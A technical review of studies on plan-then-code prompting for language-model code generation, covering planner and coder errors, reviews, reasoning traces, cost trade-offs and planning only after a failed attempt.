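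The study by Pan and colleagues complements this result. Their coders kept the problem text, and vague comments hurt the coders' results far more than reworded ones did. Unfamiliar wording in a plan therefore seems to matter little when the original text is available. The danger in a concrete plan is an incorrect detail, such as "delimiter".

### When losing a cue shows less than it seems to

A change of wording can lower a model's score without making the model worse at solving problems. HumanEval's problems and solutions have been public since 2021, and Akli and colleagues cite earlier work that found overlaps of 8% to 18% with training datasets. A familiar function name may lead a model to reproduce a memorised solution. If a plan hides the name, the model has to work the solution out, and its score can fall.

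A drop in HumanEval score alone can't show whether planning disrupts reasoning or the recall of memorised solutions, so researchers need more evidence to conclude that it disrupts reasoning. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants a working program, since a memorised solution is as good as a new one.

A programmer can also learn something about the task from a name like `remove_duplicates`, so a model that uses the name is not necessarily recalling a memorised solution. But a familiar phrase can lead a model to the wrong memorised solution, and a plan that avoids the phrase could then help.

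Akli and colleagues describe a LiveCodeBench problem in which countries are in a row and some of each country's currency can be exchanged for the next country's. One model processed the exchanges from last to first, so money exchanged into one country's currency could not then be exchanged for the next, and its program gave 3 instead of 5. After the researchers changed "currency" to "resource" and "countries" to "entities", the model worked from first to last and got the right answer. They suggest that the word "currency" had triggered a pattern of working through financial conversions in reverse.

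This explanation is hard to check for a single problem, and the overall figures give it little support. Across the ten models, vaguer wording led to 411 newly solved problems and about 430 newly failed ones. The published totals imply that typos and formatting noise, which don't make the wording vaguer, led to another 296 gains and 338 losses. Many programs evidently switch between passing and failing after almost any change to the prompt.

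The researchers also found that 69 problems improved for at least two models after vaguer wording, which they take as a sign that the original texts were misleading. But if the 411 gains had been spread at random across the 1,055 problems, about 60 problems would have improved for two or more models. When the researchers removed a requirement instead, 27 problems improved for at least two models, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Some problem texts may well mislead models, but these counts would be about the same if none did.

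### An experiment that would test the mechanism

No published experiment seems to test the whole mechanism directly. Such an experiment would have to compare abstract and concrete versions of the same plan, with the problem text kept or removed and with names kept or changed. For now, the mechanism is an inference from studies of surface cues and from individual regressions such as the "delimeter" case.

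An experiment could use problems newer than the coder's training data, to limit memorisation. For each problem, the researchers would write an abstract and a concrete version of one correct plan and check that both describe the same algorithm. The coder would receive each version with and without the problem text. It would also solve every problem directly, without a plan.

The researchers would then repeat everything with uninformative names, changed consistently in the problem text, the plan, the signature and the tests. Every prompt has to include the signature. Without it, tests may fail just because a function or parameter has a different name, as Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*.

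For the prompts that include the problem text, let s be the pass@1 score. The main quantity would be

$$D = (s_{\text{plan}} - s_{\text{direct}})_{\text{original names}} - (s_{\text{plan}} - s_{\text{direct}})_{\text{neutral names}}$$

If plans displace useful names, planning should help less when the original names are present than when there are no useful names, so D should be negative, and more negative for concrete plans than for abstract ones. If D is close to zero, the losses from planning probably have other causes.

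Another condition would change one name or output string in the plan, so that it contradicts the problem text, and leave the problem text unchanged. Counting how often the code follows the plan would show how often such a contradiction causes a failure. The effects could easily be only a few points, so the experiment would need many hundreds of problems, preferably with several programs for each.

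### Keeping the original text

The evidence is good enough to support a simple precaution, which is to give the coder the original problem text as well as the plan and to let the text override the plan. The second prompt could end like this:

```
Use the plan as a guide to the algorithm.
If it disagrees with the problem text, follow the problem text.
Copy names, signatures and output strings from the problem text
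exactly, including any unusual spelling.
```

None of these studies measured what such an instruction adds, but including one takes very little effort. Keeping the text matters more, because the coder can't follow a detail it never receives.

A short list of important details can't safely replace the full text. When Tian and Zhang amplified only the words that programmers had marked as important, the average gain on HumanEval was 3.7 points, compared with 5.5 when they amplified the whole description. People can't reliably tell which words a model needs, and a planner may be no better at it.

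Keeping the problem text doesn't guarantee that the coder will follow it, so names and formats are worth checking. A program can compare the function's signature with the required one, and running the examples from the problem text catches many other mismatches. In the "delimeter" case, running the example with the list [1, 2, 3] would probably have exposed the error.

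## When the code does not carry out the plan

A program can still fail when the plan is correct and the prompt contains every name and format the tests require. When translating the plan into code, the coder can misread or skip a step, or write code that crashes.

### Coding from a known solution

Giving a model a solution that already works can test its coding separately from its planning. *Isolating Language-Coding from Problem-Solving* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 333 LeetCode problems in Python, C++ and Rust. DeepSeek-R1 condensed popular solutions that had passed LeetCode's tests into about a dozen lines of pseudocode each. Ten models, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters, then wrote programs from the problem description or from the pseudocode. The table gives average pass@1 in percent, first from the description and then from the pseudocode.

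| Language | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 63 → 83 | 29 → 75 | 9 → 58 | 38 → 75 |
| C++ | 60 → 80 | 27 → 64 | 10 → 42 | 35 → 66 |
| Rust | 50 → 65 | 19 → 40 | 5 → 25 | 28 → 46 |

Pseudocode roughly doubled the Python score, but a quarter of the Python programs and more than half of the Rust programs still failed. That is a high failure rate for a task so close to translation: the Python pseudocode averages 11 lines, and the solutions it describes average 14. The real rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers dropped 22 items that no model solved in ten attempts. They attributed these failures to faulty pseudocode, but some of the items may just have been hard to implement.

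Wu and colleagues kept types out of the pseudocode so that it would suit all three languages. In one problem, the pseudocode sets `pos` to the length of a list minus one, then runs a loop that lowers it by one on each pass while `pos >= 0`. This works in Python. In Rust, the length of a list is an unsigned number, which can't go below zero, so subtracting one from zero stops the program or produces an enormous number, depending on the compiler settings. Only the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model converted the length to a signed number first.

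GPT-4o-mini scored lower with pseudocode than without it on 16 of the Python problems, in some cases because it misinterpreted a phrase such as "cumulative sums". It could solve these problems using its own approach but not the one the pseudocode described.

On contest problems, Hadhoud and colleagues found a larger gap. An expert's explanation of the solution raised the average pass rate on the hardest third of their problems only from 8.0% to 16.5%. They attribute the remaining failures to implementation, which probably overstates its role. The experts wrote for experienced contestants and assumed knowledge of standard techniques, so the model often had to work out part of the algorithm as well as implement it.

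They also had a former contest medallist judge 22 explanations that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had written for themselves. Of the 15 that the judge considered correct, 12 led to accepted programs, two to programs that were too slow and one to a program that crashed. None of the seven incorrect explanations led to an accepted program. A correct plan usually became a correct program for these two strong models, though 15 plans are a small sample.

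### Errors under identical plans

Jin and colleagues also examined errors in the code itself by inspecting the 174 cases in which a smaller and a larger coder had the same SCoT plan and only one succeeded.

| Error in the failed program | Smaller coder failed | Larger coder failed | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type or boundary error | 71 | 36 | 61.5% |
| Code detached from the plan | 32 | 5 | 21.3% |
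| Incomplete logic | 10 | 12 | 12.6% |
| Other | 6 | 2 | 4.6% |
| Total | 119 | 55 | 100% |

The totals differ by two from those in the paper's breakdown by benchmark (117 and 57), so two cases are probably in the wrong column in one of the tables.

Type and boundary errors seem to be common at every model size, accounting for 60% of the smaller models' failures and 65% of the larger models'. Jin and colleagues treat these errors as a weakness of small models, which made 71 of the 107, but small models also failed more often overall. Code detached from the plan, with missing imports or inconsistent variable names, is more typical of small models. It accounts for 27% of their failures and 9% of the larger models'. Incomplete logic is more typical of the larger models, at 22% of failures compared with 8% for the smaller ones.

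A boundary error occurred when GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 had to insert a number into a sorted list. The plan was to shift the larger elements one place to the right and put the new number in the gap. A program built around GPT-3.5's faulty line would look something like this:

```python
def insert_sorted(lst, x):
    index = len(lst)
    while index > 0 and lst[index - 1] > x:
        lst[index] = lst[index - 1]
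        index -= 1
    lst[index] = x
    return lst
```

For the list [1, 3, 5] and the number 4, `index` starts at 3. The program tries to copy the 5 into position 3, but the list has only positions 0 to 2, so Python stops with an `IndexError`. GPT-5 first added an empty place with `lst.append(None)`, after which the same steps work. The plan was sound, but it needed a list with room for another element.

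On a HumanEval problem about whether the product of two fractions is a whole number, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cancelled common factors with `math.gcd` but never imported `math`, so its program stopped with a `NameError`. The 7-billion-parameter version imported the function and passed. Jin and colleagues use this case to illustrate an error they associate with small models, although here the larger one made it. The program also didn't need the library, because for the fractions a/b and c/d it could just test whether `(a * c) % (b * d)` is zero.

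Their example of incomplete logic is the second-smallest-element problem from the start of this reference. Both Qwen2.5 coders received a plan that included a check for edge cases, but the 7-billion-parameter model left out the last check, which returns None if the program never found a second value. For [1, 1], its program would therefore return infinity, the placeholder it started with.

SCoT plans state the types of inputs and outputs, yet most of the classified failures were type or boundary errors. Stating types evidently doesn't prevent these errors, because a type line describes only what enters and leaves the function and leaves the steps inside to the coder. In the list insertion example, the faulty program takes a list and a number and returns a list, as the plan says. Its mistake concerns the list's length halfway through the computation, just as the Rust mistake concerned a variable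 inside the function.

Jin and colleagues didn't test the same plans without types, so types may still have prevented some errors. But the effect is unlikely to be large, because ChatGPT's scores fell by less than a point when Li and colleagues removed the input and output lines from SCoT.

The 174 cases are also a small part of the failures. Judging by the coders' scores, both members of a pair failed with the same plan in about 1,050 other cases, which Jin and colleagues did not classify. Some must come from wrong plans or from benchmark problems that leave out the function's name, so the shares in the table may not hold for failures in general.

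### Steps that were clear only to the planner

Lyu and colleagues also sorted by cause the 113 failures in which the plan was sound but the code was wrong. The coder misunderstood a central concept in about 37 of them and left out a branch for a special condition in 25. In 22, the plan mentioned an edge case without stating the right result. The other failures involved steps with complicated logic (18) or phrases about quantity and position, such as "at least as much as" (11).

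One HumanEval problem requires adding the absolute values of a list of numbers and multiplying the total by the product of their signs, where the sign of zero is 0. The plan described the multiplication correctly but did not explain the rule for zero, and the coder left that rule out. If the code counts zero as positive, it returns 1 for [0, 1] instead of 0.

One could equally call this plan incomplete. Whether a step is detailed enough depends on who implements it, so calling the plan sound and the code wrong is partly a judgement about how much the coder should have known. Lyu and colleagues' remedy addresses both the plan and the code. It adds a call to the model that explains the plan's concepts, conditions and edge cases before coding, and then checks the program against that explanation. Together with rewordings of the original request, this repaired between 40.0% and 88.9% of the failures,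 depending on the system and benchmark.

### Review after coding

Jan Miller's experiment, in which a larger model's plans failed to help a smaller coder, also tested the larger model as a reviewer. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B wrote a program without a plan, Qwen3-32B checked it for bugs, and the coder revised the program if the reviewer found any. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
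|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 81.1 | 78.0 |
| Larger model alone | 89.0 | 84.1 |
| Plan, then code | 80.5 | 75.6 |
| Code, then review | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Code, review, then run the sample cases | 93.3 | 90.2 |

In 12 of the 15 regressions under plan-then-code, the algorithm was usable but the code was faulty. Seven of these programs had missing imports, and five translated the algorithm incorrectly. Two other programs were needlessly complicated because the planner described edge cases that don't exist, and the last regression was the "delimeter" case.

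The 15 regressions and 14 gains probably describe results on the original HumanEval tests, because they match the fall from 133 to 132 solved problems there but don't match the HumanEval+ scores. The drop is not statistically significant on either set of tests, since even four losses and no gains on HumanEval+ would give p = 0.125.

The evidence for a gain from review is much stronger. Review raised the number of problems solved on HumanEval+ by 16, where the coder alone had failed 36. It can therefore have fixed at most 36 problems and broken 20, and even that split would be significant by the usual approximation. A reviewer should have an advantage here, since a missing import or an unsafe index doesn't exist until there is code to inspect.

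Still, the comparison favors review in one respect, because the review method also gave the coder a list of permitted imports, and missing imports were the largest group of planning failures. The scoring software kept only the function body, so it may have contributed to these failures by discarding imports written above the function. Miller attributes the missing imports to the coder.

Using the larger model alone would give more than half of the gain. Review solved six more problems than the larger model did alone, but this difference would be statistically significant only if review also solved every problem the larger model had solved. The larger model worked alone with thinking mode off but reviewed with it on, so its solo score might be too low for a fair comparison.

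On MBPP+, a 378-problem set with shorter descriptions, review raised the score only from 67.5% to 69.8%. Miller's explanation is that a reviewer needs a detailed specification to recognise a bug. Having the larger model write extra examples and edge cases before the review made no difference on this set. Miller reports no plan-then-code result for MBPP+, so the claim that review beats planning comes from one benchmark and one pair of models.

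### Small coders that lose their way

Telling a small code model to reason first can make its code worse, even when nobody supplies a plan. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, each in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The researchers placed the comment "Think step by step before implementing" before each problem, and later repeated the test on larger Qwen models. The table gives pass@1 on HumanEval in percent.

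| Model | Base: direct | Base: step by step | Tuned: direct | Tuned: step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 9.1 | 6.7 | 67.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

The comment lowered the score of the tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by 15.2 points, but had no significant effect on the larger tuned models or on DeepSeek. On MBPP, the same Qwen model's score fell by 3.6 points.

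Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the loss came from a limit of 512 tokens per answer. With the comment, the tuned model's average answer grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share cut off before the code was complete rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. All of the cut-off answers failed. Among answers that fitted within the limit, the pass rate still fell from 66.7% to 52.3%. The study doesn't show whether these failures came from bad reasoning or from code that didn't match good reasoning.

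The gains for base models are weaker evidence about reasoning than they look. Without the comment, the 14-billion-parameter base model solved fewer problems than the 7-billion-parameter one, and the smallest Qwen base model hit the token limit on nearly half the problems. Many direct answers evidently failed for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. On the 82 problems held back for a later test, the smallest Qwen base model scored 4.9% when answering directly, 15.9% with the step-by-step comment and 22.0% with the comment "Use type hints throughout", which doesn't ask for reasoning.

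Another test on the held-back problems used the comment "Plan your solution before coding", which is closer to plan-then-code prompting. With it, the tuned Qwen model solved one more of 82 HumanEval problems than with direct generation and three fewer of 250 MBPP problems. The tuned DeepSeek model gained two and lost one. With "think step by step", the tuned Qwen model solved 11 fewer of the same HumanEval problems. Two instructions that mean nearly the same thing to a person can therefore have very different effects on a small model.

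No single comment suited every model, so Ghoshal and colleagues built a router that chooses one of 12 comment styles, including no comment, for each problem. The model reads the problem without a comment, and the router takes its internal activations from about an eighth of the way through its layers. A small neural network uses these activations to predict how likely each style is to lead to a passing program, and the router picks the style with the highest prediction. Choosing a style takes 84 milliseconds, compared with about 2.6 seconds to generate the code, but the network must be trained for each model on problems already attempted in all 12 styles.

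For the tuned Qwen model on HumanEval, the router scored 53.7%, compared with 34.1% for always using the step-by-step comment (p = 0.012) and 47.6% for direct generation. The router scored below the best single style in all eight settings, though the researchers emphasise that the difference was not statistically significant in seven of them. They picked the best style using the test results, which gives that style a small unfair advantage, but someone who has already tried all 12 styles on a sample of problems could keep the one that did best.

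### What a coder needs in order to use a plan

The effects of planner and coder can be separated with a simple formula. Let a be the share of plans that are sound, u the coder's pass rate with a sound plan, and w its pass rate with a faulty one:

$$\text{pass@1} = a\,u + (1-a)\,w$$

For the 22 explanations that Hadhoud and colleagues had judged, a was 15/22, u was 12/15 and w was zero, which gives a score of 12/22, or 55%. A better planner raises a, but it can't raise the score above u unless its plans are also easier to implement, so u measures how well a coder can use plans.

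Wu and colleagues come close to measuring u directly. The table gives pass@1 in percent on their medium problems, again first from the description and then from correct pseudocode.

| Coder | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 56 → 94 | 47 → 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 → 88 | 21 → 57 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 → 68 | 3 → 23 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 8 → 46 | 0 → 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 → 41 | 0 → 7 |

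Phi-3.5-4B could make good use of a pseudocode solution when writing Python, but almost none when writing Rust. It could not supply the Rust details that the pseudocode left out. The problem can't be that the model was too small to follow the algorithms, since they were largely the same for both languages. The same kind of detail separates the successful programs from the failed ones in the earlier cases: a Python list has to grow before its elements can shift, `math` needs an import, and an unsigned number can't go below zero.

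To use a plan, a coder must be able to write correct code in the target language once it knows the algorithm. It must also understand the plan's terms and carry out every step, including the last check. A weak coder that only partly meets these requirements can still gain a great deal, as small coders did with strong planners in the study by Wang and colleagues, but it will fail to turn a large share of good plans into correct code.

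Comparing finished code with the plan is not a reliable way to find where the code fails to carry it out. *Pseudo2CodeQA* (Rahman, Koana and Danish, 2026) reports human ratings of programs from its own system, which writes pseudocode first. On hard tasks, the programs averaged 4.70 out of 5 for following the pseudocode and 4.69 for correctness, but passed only 71% of the tests. Either the code followed flawed pseudocode or the raters missed errors, and the high correctness ratings suggest that they missed many. The paper also presents 300 tasks with checked pseudocode, but it doesn't report separate results with and without the pseudocode, so the benchmark can't yet show how well models code from a given solution.

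Running the code is a better check. The faulty list insertion and the missing import both crash when a test reaches the bad line, and an error message that names the line is easy to act on. When Miller's system also ran the sample cases from the problem text and returned any error to the coder, it solved four more problems than with review alone. It is also worth giving the coder a few plans taken from known solutions before switching to a stronger planner, because if the coder fails with those, the planner isn't the main problem.

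## Models that already reason, and choosing when to plan

Many experiments on plan-then-code prompting used models without a thinking mode, or with it switched off. When thinking mode is on, much of the text the model writes before the program already serves as a plan.

### What a reasoning trace contains

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) read 1,150 reasoning traces that five open models had written for 230 Python functions from real projects. They found four phases in nearly all the traces: gathering requirements, planning a solution, writing code and reflecting on it. In the planning phase, the models recalled useful library functions, laid out the order of operations, compared approaches and noted ambiguities. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1-7B planned to define a method, check inside it whether a path exists, and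 return True or False accordingly.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, estimated how much of a trace is planning. They divided 104 traces into short segments and labelled each by its main activity. In code generation, the model was choosing an implementation in 43.0% of the segments, checking one in 34.3% and working out what the task required in 17.1%. The models often alternated between choosing and checking. The shares are approximate, because the two annotators initially agreed on only 68.6% of the labels and the sample excluded traces longer than 3,000 tokens.

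In one of the longer traces, Qwen3-32B produced 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 103-token answer when asked to write a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list. It spent 1,175 tokens on understanding the task, 1,496 on choosing a method, 1,541 on drafting code, 2,923 on revising it, and the last 295 on writing out and checking the solution. A plan requested after this reasoning would mostly summarise a choice the model had already made.

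Models can also learn this order in training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, question whether a model needs to learn reasoning before coding, and built a dataset that separates the two. If a training example puts the code first, the reasoning cannot influence that code directly and can help only by changing the model's weights. The training data for *BashCoder-R1* (2026), a model for shell scripts, always puts the plan first so that people can audit the reasoning behind a script, rather than to improve accuracy. Such an audit makes little sense if the model writes the reasoning after the script.

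### Asking a reasoning model for a plan

Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) ran the most direct test of requesting a plan with thinking mode on, in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*. They tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks. One of the instructions they added, Plan-and-Solve, was to devise a plan and then carry it out. It did not consistently improve accuracy. The instruction was present while the models were thinking, so the test doesn't show what a separate plan would add after the thinking had finished.

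Evidence on separate plans is mixed. In Hadhoud and colleagues' contest experiment, writing an editorial before the code helped some reasoning models and hurt others. GPT-5.6-Sol gained little from its own plans on LiveCodeBench, even with thinking mode off.

Replacing a model's usual reasoning with something shorter is riskier than adding a plan to it. Twist and colleagues also told the models to briefly consider inputs, outputs, edge cases and design choices instead of reasoning step by step. Qwen3-8B kept about the same accuracy and ran out of tokens far less often. Qwen3-32B, which had rarely run out of tokens, lost 17 to 19 percentage points of accuracy with this prompt and with another that asked for brief reasoning.

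Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, varied the length of the plan. They had six reasoning models set out their reasoning in numbered steps for 100 BigCodeBench tasks. The models averaged 6.3 steps per task, so these were closer to requested plans than to raw traces. When a model failed a task, the researchers asked it for 10% to 100% more steps. Success rates rose at some lengths but not others, with no steady trend. These runs were all second attempts, and some would have succeeded without the extra steps.

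For tasks that a model had solved, the researchers asked it for a plan with fewer steps. On ordinary tasks, the models least affected often still succeeded with 10% to 40% fewer steps, but on hard tasks most models failed after a 10% cut. The evidence on hard tasks is weak, because there were only 14 of them and each model had solved between two and five. In one failure, a model cut its plan from seven steps to four and dropped the steps for reading the input file, writing the output file and returning its path, so the program failed.

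A prompt can also ask for tests instead of a plan. Halim and colleagues noticed that reasoning traces containing test cases were followed by correct code more often, so they told the models to write tests before the program. All five models improved, but only by one to five tasks out of 230. Task difficulty may explain the original correlation, since the models wrote tests for 40% of the self-contained tasks but for fewer than 11% of the much harder tasks that depended on other project code.

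None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in late 2026. Wang, Sun and colleagues included models only up to GPT-5.6-Sol in their broad comparison of planners and coders, and they turned thinking mode off where the model allowed it. These studies therefore don't show whether a requested plan helps the strongest models after they have reasoned at length, or whether plans from those models would help weaker coders more than GPT-5.6-Sol's did.

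### What thinking costs

Thinking mode is the main alternative to a short plan, and it uses far more tokens. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B five times with thinking mode on and five times with it off. Problems in HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro require a function from the original benchmark and a harder one that calls it. BugsInPy contains real bugs from Python projects. The table gives average success rates in percent.

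| Benchmark | Tasks | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Median thinking tokens | Runs with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 3,318 | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1 | 69.5 | 2,221 | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5 | 7.9 | 3,469 | 4 of 5 |

On MBPP Pro, the gain is about five tasks. If the median is typical, the model used roughly 160,000 thinking tokens for each additional task it solved, compared with about 60,000 on HumanEval Pro. Halim and colleagues also found little benefit on their 230 tasks. Reasoning raised the number solved from 63 to 68 for Qwen3-8B and from 69 to 71 for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 57 to 49 for Qwen3-1.7B.

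The results were very different on contest problems, where turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 30 on CodeContests in experiments by Twist and colleagues. Long reasoning seems to help when the difficult part is finding an algorithm, which is also when a strong external plan helps most.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a coder needs the whole trace. They cut stored traces short and had Qwen3-32B, with reasoning off, write a program from the problem and the remaining text. It solved 76.8% of HumanEval Pro with its own full traces, 74.2% with the first half of each trace, 72.0% with the first quarter, and 71.1% with no trace, so half the trace kept only about half the benefit. The researchers emphasise that none of the losses from shortening the traces was significant after they corrected for 180 tests. But across the four source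 models and the two code-generation benchmarks, the first half of a trace gave a lower score than the full trace in seven of eight comparisons, by 1.4 points on average.

Reasoning can also use up all the tokens a model is allowed. Twist and colleagues limited each answer to about 32,000 tokens. If a model reaches the limit while still reasoning, which they call overflow, it returns no program. Overflow was rare for most models on short functions, but for several combinations of model and benchmark it affected more than half the answers. In 94% of these cases, the model was repeating the same text.

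Those rates may be higher than in normal use, because the researchers always took the most likely token. Halim and colleagues tried the same setting and saw repetitive reasoning and timeouts, so they used the developers' recommended temperature of 0.6. For models that overflow, limiting the reasoning works better than asking for brevity. In one test, after a fixed number of tokens, the software inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model had to answer. With a suitable limit, NVIDIA's CodeReason-7B gained almost 20 points on average. The researchers chose that limit after seeing the scores, so a user who had to guess it would probably gain less.

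### Planning only after a failure

If many problems don't need a plan, a system can try them without one first. Yoon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PaT*, call this planning after trial. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The coder writes five programs directly from the problem text.
2. A model writes test cases, which join any sample cases in the text. There are about seven per problem.
3. If one program passes every test, the system returns it and stops.
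4. Otherwise, the planner rewrites the main function so that it calls new helper functions, and describes what each helper must do.
5. The system solves each helper by the same procedure, to a maximum depth of three.
6. It combines the parts and runs the tests again. If more tests pass than before but some still fail, the planner tries again with the finished helpers available. If the number does not rise, the system returns the previous program.

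For a function that adds up the common prime factors of two numbers, the plan might include one helper that lists the prime factors of a number and another that finds the elements two lists share. For 12 and 18, the first helper returns 2 and 3 for each number, the second returns 2 and 3 as the shared factors, and the main function returns their sum, 5. This plan is partly code, unlike the short prose plans in most other studies. The planner is told only that direct attempts failed. Unlike a reviewer who checks finished code, it doesn't receive the failed programs.

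The table gives the average score in percent over HumanEval, MBPP and the versions of both with extra tests. The same model plans and codes, with thinking mode off. The number in brackets is the cost relative to one direct attempt by that model. FunCoder, an earlier system, makes a plan for every problem.

| Model | Direct | Best of five | FunCoder | PaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 (1.0) | 76.9 (3.4) | 81.2 (8.3) | 83.1 (4.9) |
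| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 (1.0) | 77.8 (3.5) | 83.8 (9.4) | 85.6 (5.0) |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.8 (1.0) | 81.1 (3.6) | 84.8 (8.8) | 86.2 (4.9) |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.4 (1.0) | 85.6 (3.5) | 87.7 (8.9) | 88.4 (5.1) |

PaT scored 0.7 to 2.0 points higher than FunCoder at a little over half the cost. The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Timing of planning is not the only difference between the two systems, because FunCoder also generates twice as many programs for each part and chooses among them by how well they agree with each other, not by a strict test.

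The comparison with direct generation doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because PaT also uses extra attempts and generated tests. The study lacks a baseline that follows PaT's first three steps but never plans. The closest is CodeT, which uses generated tests to choose among 11 programs. PaT beat CodeT by 2.9 to 6.5 points with the Qwen3 models, so planning probably helped.

The paper's 69% saving comes from using two models. With Qwen3-8B as coder and Qwen3-32B as planner, PaT scored 87.4%, one point less than with Qwen3-32B in both roles, at 31% of the cost. But PaT with Qwen3-32B in both roles costs five times as much as one direct attempt by that model. The mixed system costs about 1.6 times as much as the direct attempt and scores 4 points higher.

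On 500 harder problems from the contest site Codeforces, Qwen3-4B solved 18.4% directly, 29.0% with FunCoder and 34.2% with PaT. PaT used more computation than FunCoder here (17.9 times as much as a direct attempt, versus 13.0 times) because most first attempts failed and the system had to plan anyway. For Qwen3-32B, choosing the best of five programs raised the score from 30.8% to 39.8%, and PaT reached 43.0%, so most of PaT's gain could come from extra attempts.

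### A cost calculation

A simplified version of the method shows when waiting for a failure saves money. Suppose Qwen3-8B makes one direct attempt, and Qwen3-32B writes a short plan if it fails. Yoon and colleagues list prices of \$0.18 per million input tokens and \$0.70 per million output tokens for the smaller model, and \$0.70 and \$2.80 for the larger one. Assume that a problem takes 600 tokens, a plan 250 and a program 300. For a million problems, the costs are:

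| Call | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt | 600 × 0.18 + 300 × 0.70 | \$318 |
| Plan | 600 × 0.70 + 250 × 2.80 | \$1,120 |
| Code from the plan | 850 × 0.18 + 300 × 0.70 | \$363 |

Planning first costs \$1,120 + \$363 = \$1,483. If planning happens only after a failure, the cost is

$$C = D + fP$$

where D is the cost of a direct attempt, P is the cost of a plan and the code written from it, and f is the share of problems that go to the planner. Qwen3-8B solved 77.6% of the easier benchmarks directly. If tests identify every failure correctly, f is 0.224 and the total is \$318 + 0.224 × \$1,483, or about \$650. That is 56% less than planning first. The method saves money as long as f is below 1 − D/P, or 79%. On the Codeforces problems, where Qwen3-8B failed 72.8% of the time, the saving would be only 6%.

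Having Qwen3-8B write the tests can remove much of this advantage. At 600 input and 400 output tokens per problem, the tests add \$388, bringing the total to about \$1,038. Some of the tests will also be wrong. When Qwen3-4B wrote tests for HumanEval, only 63.4% of the problems had a fully correct set. If a faulty set always sends a correct program to the planner, f rises to 0.51 and the total to about \$1,459, almost the same as planning first.

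This also casts doubt on the claim by Yoon and colleagues that PaT calls the planner for only 24% of problems. That figure is the share of direct attempts that fail the benchmark's tests. PaT uses generated tests to decide when to call the planner, so the real share is probably higher.

Waiting for a failure can also improve accuracy. Let s be the share of problems solved directly, r the share of failures that a plan fixes, and l the share of solved problems that a plan would break. Then

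$$\text{plan first} = s(1-l) + (1-s)r, \qquad \text{plan after failure} = s + (1-s)r$$

The difference is sl, the regressions that planning first would cause. With s = 77.6%, r = 40% and l = 5%, planning first gives 82.7% and planning after a failure gives 86.6%. The values of r and l are illustrative, and the second formula assumes perfect tests. If the tests miss an error, the system returns the wrong program without planning.

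### Plans as a source of variety

Plans can also make repeated attempts less alike. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) describes PlanSearch, which first has a model write three to six observations about a problem. PlanSearch takes these singly and in pairs, and the model derives further observations from each combination. For each resulting combination, the model writes a solution idea and then a second idea that assumes the first is wrong. It turns every idea into pseudocode and then Python, usually producing 300 to 400 programs per problem.

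The table gives results on LiveCodeBench problems from May to September 2024. A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. In the fourth column, the model writes one idea before each program, without combining observations.

| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts, one idea each | 200 attempts, PlanSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
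| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

The paper's abstract compares the 77.0% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored with PlanSearch and 200 attempts to 41.4%, the best single-attempt score among the models that don't reason at length, which DeepSeek-Coder-V2 achieved. When Claude had 200 attempts both with and without PlanSearch, PlanSearch raised its score by 21.4 points.

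Even this fairer comparison doesn't show that planning improves a single attempt. Suppose that without a plan, a model always solves problem A and always uses the same wrong method for problem B. Its pass@1 and pass@200 are both 50%. Now suppose that varied plans lead to a correct program 60% of the time on A and 10% on B. Pass@1 falls to 35%, but pass@200 rises to almost 100%, because 200 attempts will nearly always include a correct one for each problem.

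Wang, Cassano and colleagues report that PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most notably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench. They also had GPT-4o-mini write five ideas for each of 75 problems and 25 programs for each idea. The programs for a given idea tended to nearly all pass or nearly all fail. Success with a single plan therefore depends largely on whether its idea is right, and trying many different plans makes it more likely that at least one is.

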